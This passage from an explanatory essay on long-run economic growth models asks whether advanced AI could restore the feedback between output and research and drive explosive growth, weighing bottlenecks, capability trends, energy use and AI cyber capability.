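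A shrinking population makes matters worse. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, finds that in standard models living standards stop rising while the population gradually vanishes. His earlier equation shows why. If the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage each year, the total amount of research still to come is finite, so technology approaches a ceiling:

final A ÷ current A = [1 + β·g/(λ·d)]^(1/β)

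Here g is the current growth rate of technology and d is the yearly rate at which the number of researchers falls. Women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average, according to Jones, and a stable population needs about 2.1. With generations 30 years apart and no migration, the population would shrink by about 0.7% a year. If d is also 0.7%, g is 1%, λ is 1 and β is 3.1, technology can rise by only about 73% in total from its current level.

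Jones also finds that a society can become trapped in this decline if it adopts the best policies too late. However, world population is still growing, and the number of researchers could rise for decades as more people in poorer countries get the necessary education. The result also assumes that people do the research, which AI could change.

### Several explanations for one curve

Solow opened his 1956 paper by warning that a conclusion is suspect if it depends on one special assumption that is doubtful. The warning applies to all these models, including his own. His steady growth depends on technology improving at a fixed rate. Roodman's explosion, at the research productivity he estimated, depends on population rising with output. Jones's slowdown depends on new ideas continuing to get harder to find.

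A growth model can show that an explanation is coherent. In Roodman's simulations, for example, an economy can stagnate for centuries and then take off without any outside event to start it. This answers the objection that such a sudden change must have had a sudden cause, but it does not establish that the industrial revolution happened that way.

Very different models reproduce the curve, so its shape is not enough to identify the cause. Roodman lists more than a dozen such models. In many of them, people move from one way of producing to another, such as from farming to manufacturing. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura emphasized education. In their model an economy can settle at either a low or a high income, and which it reaches may depend on luck. Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti argued that poor societies had too few projects to spread the risks of investment, which made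 growth slow and uncertain.

Choosing between these models requires evidence other than total output. If Galor is right, the return to schooling should have risen before families became smaller. If investment risk held growth back, the places that first found ways to share that risk should have grown first. Researchers can test both predictions using records for individual countries.

The models also cover only part of the take-off claim. They do not represent military power separately, and Roodman counts spending on workers' health and longevity as investment in labour. The models therefore cannot show that better health raised income or that economic growth produced deadlier weapons.

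The growth models differ most clearly on what happens when the number of researchers stops growing. Jones's equation predicts that growth will fade, whereas growth can continue in models where research spreads over more and more products. The next few decades may test these predictions, as long as people still do most of the research.

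## What the record implies for advanced AI

Several researchers who study long-run growth ask whether advanced AI could cause another take-off. They draw three inferences from history: that a change as large as the industrial revolution has happened once and could happen again, that AI could restore the feedback loop between output and invention that broke when families became smaller, and that growth has moved to faster modes before and may do so again. These inferences rest on different evidence, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

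### Whether a change this large could happen again

Muehlhauser measured possible future changes against the industrial revolution. He cited an estimate that curing all cancers would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy, whereas the world average has risen by 36 years since pre-industrial times. He thought AI systems that could automate most human labour would very probably have a far larger effect than such a cure, though he had no precise estimate.

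One past case shows that a change of this size is possible, but not how likely another one is. Laplace's rule estimates the chance that an event will happen in the next period by adding one to the number of times it has happened, then dividing by the number of periods so far plus two. The industrial revolution occurred once in the thirty centuries on Muehlhauser's chart, which gives 2/32, or about 6%, for the next century. World output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, so counting doublings instead of centuries gives 2/17, or about 12%, for each doubling. At 3% growth, a century contains just over four doublings, which makes the chance for the next century about 41%. History does not show which way of counting is right, and neither calculation uses any information about AI.

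Hanson's growth modes add only one more transition to learn from. Karnofsky acknowledged on Cold Takes that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, though he considered Hanson's projection a reasonable best guess. Growth would be dramatic even if output took much longer to double than the days Hanson projects. If the next mode doubled output every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would multiply output a million-fold and end after forty years.

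The historical record is more useful for answering people who think steady growth since 1900 rules out explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defined explosive growth as 30% a year, which would double world output every two to three years. The electrification of Britain and the United States lasted from 1880 to 1950, and at ten times that pace it would have taken seven years. Ten thousand years ago, by the estimates Davidson used, world output took about 3,000 years to double, and it now takes 20 to 30 years. An economist living a thousand years ago would probably not have imagined how growth could become so fast.

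That is a good reason not to treat today's growth rate as permanent. But it is equally compatible with slower and faster growth, and Davidson considered both plausible.

### Turning output into researchers

The argument about feedback loops is more specific because it includes a mechanism that would make growth speed up. According to Davidson, the old loop between ideas and population broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. People still used extra output to buy machines such as tractors, but these could only replace farm workers, not invent better tractors.

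AI systems that could do research as well as people would restore the feedback loop between economic output and research. Higher output would pay for more computers, and better software would allow each computer to run more AI researchers. Roodman considered AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. He pointed out that computers' basic operations are already about a million times faster than the brain's.

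Machines that can replace workers would also change the return on investment. In Davidson's example, a billion good laptops would make the workers who got them more productive, but once the world had ten billion, another billion would make little difference because there would be nobody to use them. If AI systems could use the laptops as well as people do, there would be no shortage of users. New machines could then keep adding to output, and some of that output could pay for more machines.

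In the full version of his study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson uses the old loop and its later break to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900. The historical evidence for that explanation is disputed, since Garfinkel found very little empirical support for hyperbolic growth. Karnofsky replied that the case for AI-driven growth does not depend on the long-run curve. Most standard growth models, built to explain the past century, predict explosive growth if machines can replace people in both research and production. New population estimates for 5000 BCE would not change that result. Karnofsky thought the case would be somewhat weaker without the long acceleration, because history would no longer provide an example of the loop.

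Karnofsky is right that the two arguments are separate. But without the historical curve, the case rests almost entirely on the assumption that AI can replace people throughout the economy, which Davidson himself called extreme. If AI could automate only research or only production, the models would predict explosive growth for some realistic settings but not others. Karnofsky thought automating research would be enough.

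### Jones's equation with AI researchers

Ord shows how the loop would work in Jones's equation, in which ideas become harder to find as technology advances:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

In this version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of AI labour. If C is the computing power devoted to research, then

L = C·A

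Doubling the software's efficiency therefore provides twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Putting C·A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held constant, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the work they do by 2^λ. It also makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the exponent 1 + λ − β is greater than 1. The table shows the effect when λ is 1.

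| β | Exponent of A | Change in growth rate with each doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | Rises by 15% |
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
| 3.1 | −1.1 | Falls by 77% |

If β were 0.8 and the first doubling took a year, each later doubling would take 13% less time than the one before, and the equation would reach infinity after about 7.7 years. If β were 3.1, the value Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated for the American economy, progress would slow sharply unless people supplied more computing power.

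Software may not follow the same rule as the whole economy. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that the ratio of λ to β for AI software is about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. Growth accelerates if the ratio is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, so the evidence allows either outcome.

A loop can also raise growth without making it accelerate. If β is greater than λ and computing power grows at a rate c, the efficiency of AI software settles at a growth rate of

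λc/(β − λ)

With λ at 1, β at 3.1 and computing power growing by 20% a year, efficiency would grow by about 9.5% a year. If the number of human researchers grew by 20% a year instead, Jones's original formula would give about 6.5%. In this case, AI researchers make progress about 50% faster, but growth remains exponential and depends on a continuing supply of new computers.

Ord warns that this model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would have. But AI researchers could work on making their successors more intelligent, so a model that allows only gains in efficiency could underestimate progress. The equation also assumes that AI does all the research, whereas in a gradual change people would still do part of it for some time.

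### Acceleration without a singularity

The singularity in this model comes partly from the choice to raise A to a fixed power. Ord considers a different equation:

dA/dt = A·log(A)

Here the number of digits in A roughly doubles at regular intervals. If A starts at 100, it reaches 10,000 after one interval, 100 million after two and 10 quadrillion after three. A eventually grows faster than any fixed percentage rate, but it remains finite at every date. Ord suggests that AI research might grow this way if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers increased.

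The time each round of the loop takes matters more. Engineers have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the duration of one round the generation time. If each round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one, however large they are. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

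The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite.

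The result changes if a new generation of computers takes at least three months to build. The first four doublings then take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes three months. Growth accelerates for less than four years and then becomes exponential, with speed rising 16-fold each year.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Developing a new way of manufacturing chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of training a large AI model takes months. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but that software is such a small part of the system that the gains would probably run out quickly. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would first be exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI took over the work, become exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally level off. The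 period of acceleration could look hyperbolic without leading to a singularity.

AI progress might level off before reaching the limits of intelligence, because a type of chip or software had reached its own limits or because data on some subjects had run out. Change could also be fast without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, the field would still make ten years of ordinary progress every year.

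*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes detecting a singularity in advance by measuring whether the rate of improvement rises more than proportionally with capability, which corresponds to an exponent above 1 in Ord's equation. It also uses limits on power, cooling, memory and data transfer to calculate how fast a system could improve.

Ord's analysis is a problem for the first part of this proposal, because measurements over a limited range cannot establish whether a process will reach infinity. Growth could slow down or speed up beyond that range. An exponent above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but measurements of AI capability are too rough to reliably distinguish 0.95 from 1.05. The physical limits that Jafari and colleagues describe are easier to check. A data centre with a fixed power supply can perform only so many calculations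 a second on a given type of chip. Such a limit can rule out infinite growth but may still allow a very large increase.

### Bottlenecks

Even if AI research sped up enormously, the economy might not. William Nordhaus studied this question in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He argued that the outcome depends on how easily information and computing can replace other inputs, such as labour and materials. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If p is the price of computing compared with other inputs, then in a standard model

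spending on computing ÷ spending on other inputs ∝ p^(1−σ)

The effect of cheaper computing depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs. When the price of computing halves, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on other inputs rises by 41% if σ is 1.5 and falls by 29% if σ is 0.5. If σ is above 1, businesses use so much more computing as it gets cheaper that its share of the economy grows, and overall growth can accelerate. If σ is below 1, computing's share of total spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and each further improvement matters less.

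Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in economic data, including faster productivity growth, a larger share of income going to capital and a larger share of investment going into information technology. Most of the tests were negative. Some trends were in the right direction, but at their recent pace they would have taken about a century to reach the levels his model required.

These results are good evidence that ordinary computers were not about to cause an explosion. They are weaker evidence about advanced AI, because elasticity depends on what machines can do. A machine that could do everything a scientist does would be a close substitute for one, which a spreadsheet is not. The same tests would therefore be more informative with data from the next decade or two.

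*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models production as requiring many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. In the model, as machines make some tasks cheap, a larger share of spending goes to the tasks that people still have to do, and slow progress in those tasks holds back the whole economy. Farming, for example, became vastly more productive, but as food became cheaper, farming shrank to a small part of the economy in rich countries. Further improvements in farming now add little to total growth.

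Automation can therefore continue for a long time without speeding up growth. In one version of the model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and the economy grows at a steady rate. This could explain why growth in the leading countries has not accelerated since the late nineteenth century despite so much automation. But if machines could do every task, growth in the model could keep accelerating, and for some parameter values output would become infinite at a finite date.

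A simple formula shows how much the last few tasks matter. If AI does a share f of the work in a project and does it s times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual pace, the project becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − f + f/s)

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the whole project becomes only about nine times as fast. If AI does 99% of it, the project becomes about 50 times as fast. This calculation underestimates the speedup when people whose tasks AI has taken over can help with the remaining ones. But extra people cannot speed up some tasks, such as a clinical trial that must follow patients for five years.

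In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identified three ways AI could make growth explosive: the number of AI workers could grow with output, that number could grow very quickly, and automating many tasks within a short period could cause a large jump in output. They also considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and judged that most would probably not be decisive.

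They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it. The main uncertainties were how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks would slow production, how quickly automation would proceed, and how much superhuman abilities would be worth.

Davidson also considered physical bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to explosive growth, since growth requires raw materials and slow experiments as well as ideas. He put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more, with a central estimate of about 25%. He saw at least a 25% chance, with a central estimate of about 40%, that growth would instead slow until world output doubled only about every 50 years. He called both central estimates unstable.

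Davidson's minimum of 10% combined a chance of at least 30% that human-level AI would arrive early enough with a chance of at least one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. The first number now looks low to many forecasters. In 2020 the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2062. By April 2026 it was 2032, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). Raising the chance of timely human-level AI to 90% would increase Davidson's minimum to 30% without any change in his view of the economy, and the disagreement would then be mainly about bottlenecks.

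### Recent AI progress and world output

Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ enormously. O'Neill and colleagues compare studies whose predictions for 2050 range from slightly higher income to explosive growth, along with one that predicts human extinction. They attribute most of the difference to the kind of AI each study assumes. AI researchers tend to expect systems that can do almost any intellectual task, whereas most economists study systems like those already in use.

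Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives a low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. He calculated that over ten years, businesses would profitably use AI for tasks amounting to about 4.6% of the economy and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66%, or less than 0.1% a year. The calculation is useful for AI that helps people with particular tasks, but it does not test the feedback loop because it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research.

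AI capabilities have been growing much faster than output. One common measure is the time horizon developed by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on computer tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI system fails half the time. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the horizon for 80% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon for 50% success has doubled every 89 days since 2024, though other estimates published in 2026 were closer to four months.

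This looks like superexponential growth, but it could equally be a single change to a faster rate. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

The time horizon can also exaggerate how much an AI system has improved. Suppose a system has a constant 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. Its half-success horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then about 69 hours. If the hourly chance falls by just half a percentage point, to 0.5%, the horizon doubles to about 138 hours. Ord points out that the horizon could become infinite if a system never made mistakes on this kind of task, even if it were still worse than people at learning or original thought.

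O'Neill and colleagues treat each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete as a doubling of capability, and project that by 2030 AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, a 2023 model. They note that the trend may not apply to real work. But the 5,000 figure has no clear meaning apart from task length, just as a journey 5,000 times as long does not require a car 5,000 times as good.

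The research group Epoch AI has another measure of progress, a capabilities index that combines results from many tests and gives more credit for success on harder ones. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the highest score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Figures to September 2026 give about 14 points a year, so the rate has been roughly steady since the change.

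This series therefore looks more like one break followed by steady progress than a continuing acceleration. But the shape depends on the scale, as it does for life expectancy and death rates. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Epoch's index is also closer to a rating than to an amount of work, so a straight line on it does not show that AI's ability to do research is growing linearly.

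Output shows no comparable change. The world economy is still growing by about 3% a year, one-tenth of Davidson's threshold. In the United States, output per hour grew by a little over 2% a year between 2023 and 2025, faster than the roughly 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but slower than during the internet boom around 2000. Building data centres also raises measured output before the AI systems in them have made anyone more productive.

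The lack of an acceleration is evidence that recent AI systems cannot yet replace workers throughout the economy, but it is much weaker evidence about future systems. Electric power took about seventy years to spread through British and American factories and homes, so a new technology can improve for decades before it has its full effect. Bottlenecks would also keep output from changing much, even if test results were impressive.

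Growth in income per person in the leading country is a better early sign that AI is speeding up growth than world output is, because it has been close to 2% a year for so long. Faster growth in poorer countries can raise world output without any new technology, as it did after 1950. In the leading country, several years of growth at 4% or 5%, without a preceding recession to recover from, would be hard to explain by catching up.

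### Energy, health and destructive capability

If AI caused another take-off like the one after 1800, its effects should eventually appear in energy use and health as well as income. Energy use is the easiest to track. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world total, and projected about 945 by 2030. That growth of nearly 15% a year would add only about 2% to the world's 2024 electricity use, and electricity is only part of total energy use. AI could have a larger effect on energy use by making the whole economy grow. O'Neill and colleagues expect such growth to outweigh any savings from greater efficiency, because people tend to use more of a resource when it becomes cheaper.

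Health has not yet changed in a similar way, since world life expectancy in 2024 was less than a year above its level before the pandemic. By the formula in the section on length of life, adult death rates would have to keep falling by about 10% a year to add a full year to life expectancy every year.

AI might help researchers find treatments much faster, but new drugs would still have to go through trials and reach patients. These steps are examples of the bottlenecks that Aghion, Jones and Jones describe. Health would probably improve later than research speeds up, just as life expectancy in Britain lagged behind industrialization.

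Destructive capability could change sooner, at least in computer security, because an AI system can carry out an attack without factories or clinical trials. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the length of security tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Models completed about half the tasks suited to a beginner, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The institute's May 2026 results, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, were above the earlier trend.

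These results are tied to general progress in AI. The same models take both kinds of test, and a model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at finding flaws in it. The two trends rise together because they share a cause, much as useful knowledge may have raised both health and income after 1800. They provide no evidence that destructive capability helps to produce economic growth, or that growth helps to produce destructive capability.

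The tests also measure capability rather than harm. A simulated network may have no one watching for intruders, and most successful attacks on real computers steal data or interrupt services without killing anyone. But skilled AI systems could reduce the number of people needed for a serious attack, and Bostrom's argument depends on that change. Defenders can use the same systems to find weaknesses first. The benefit depends partly on how quickly organizations repair them, and many leave known flaws open for months.
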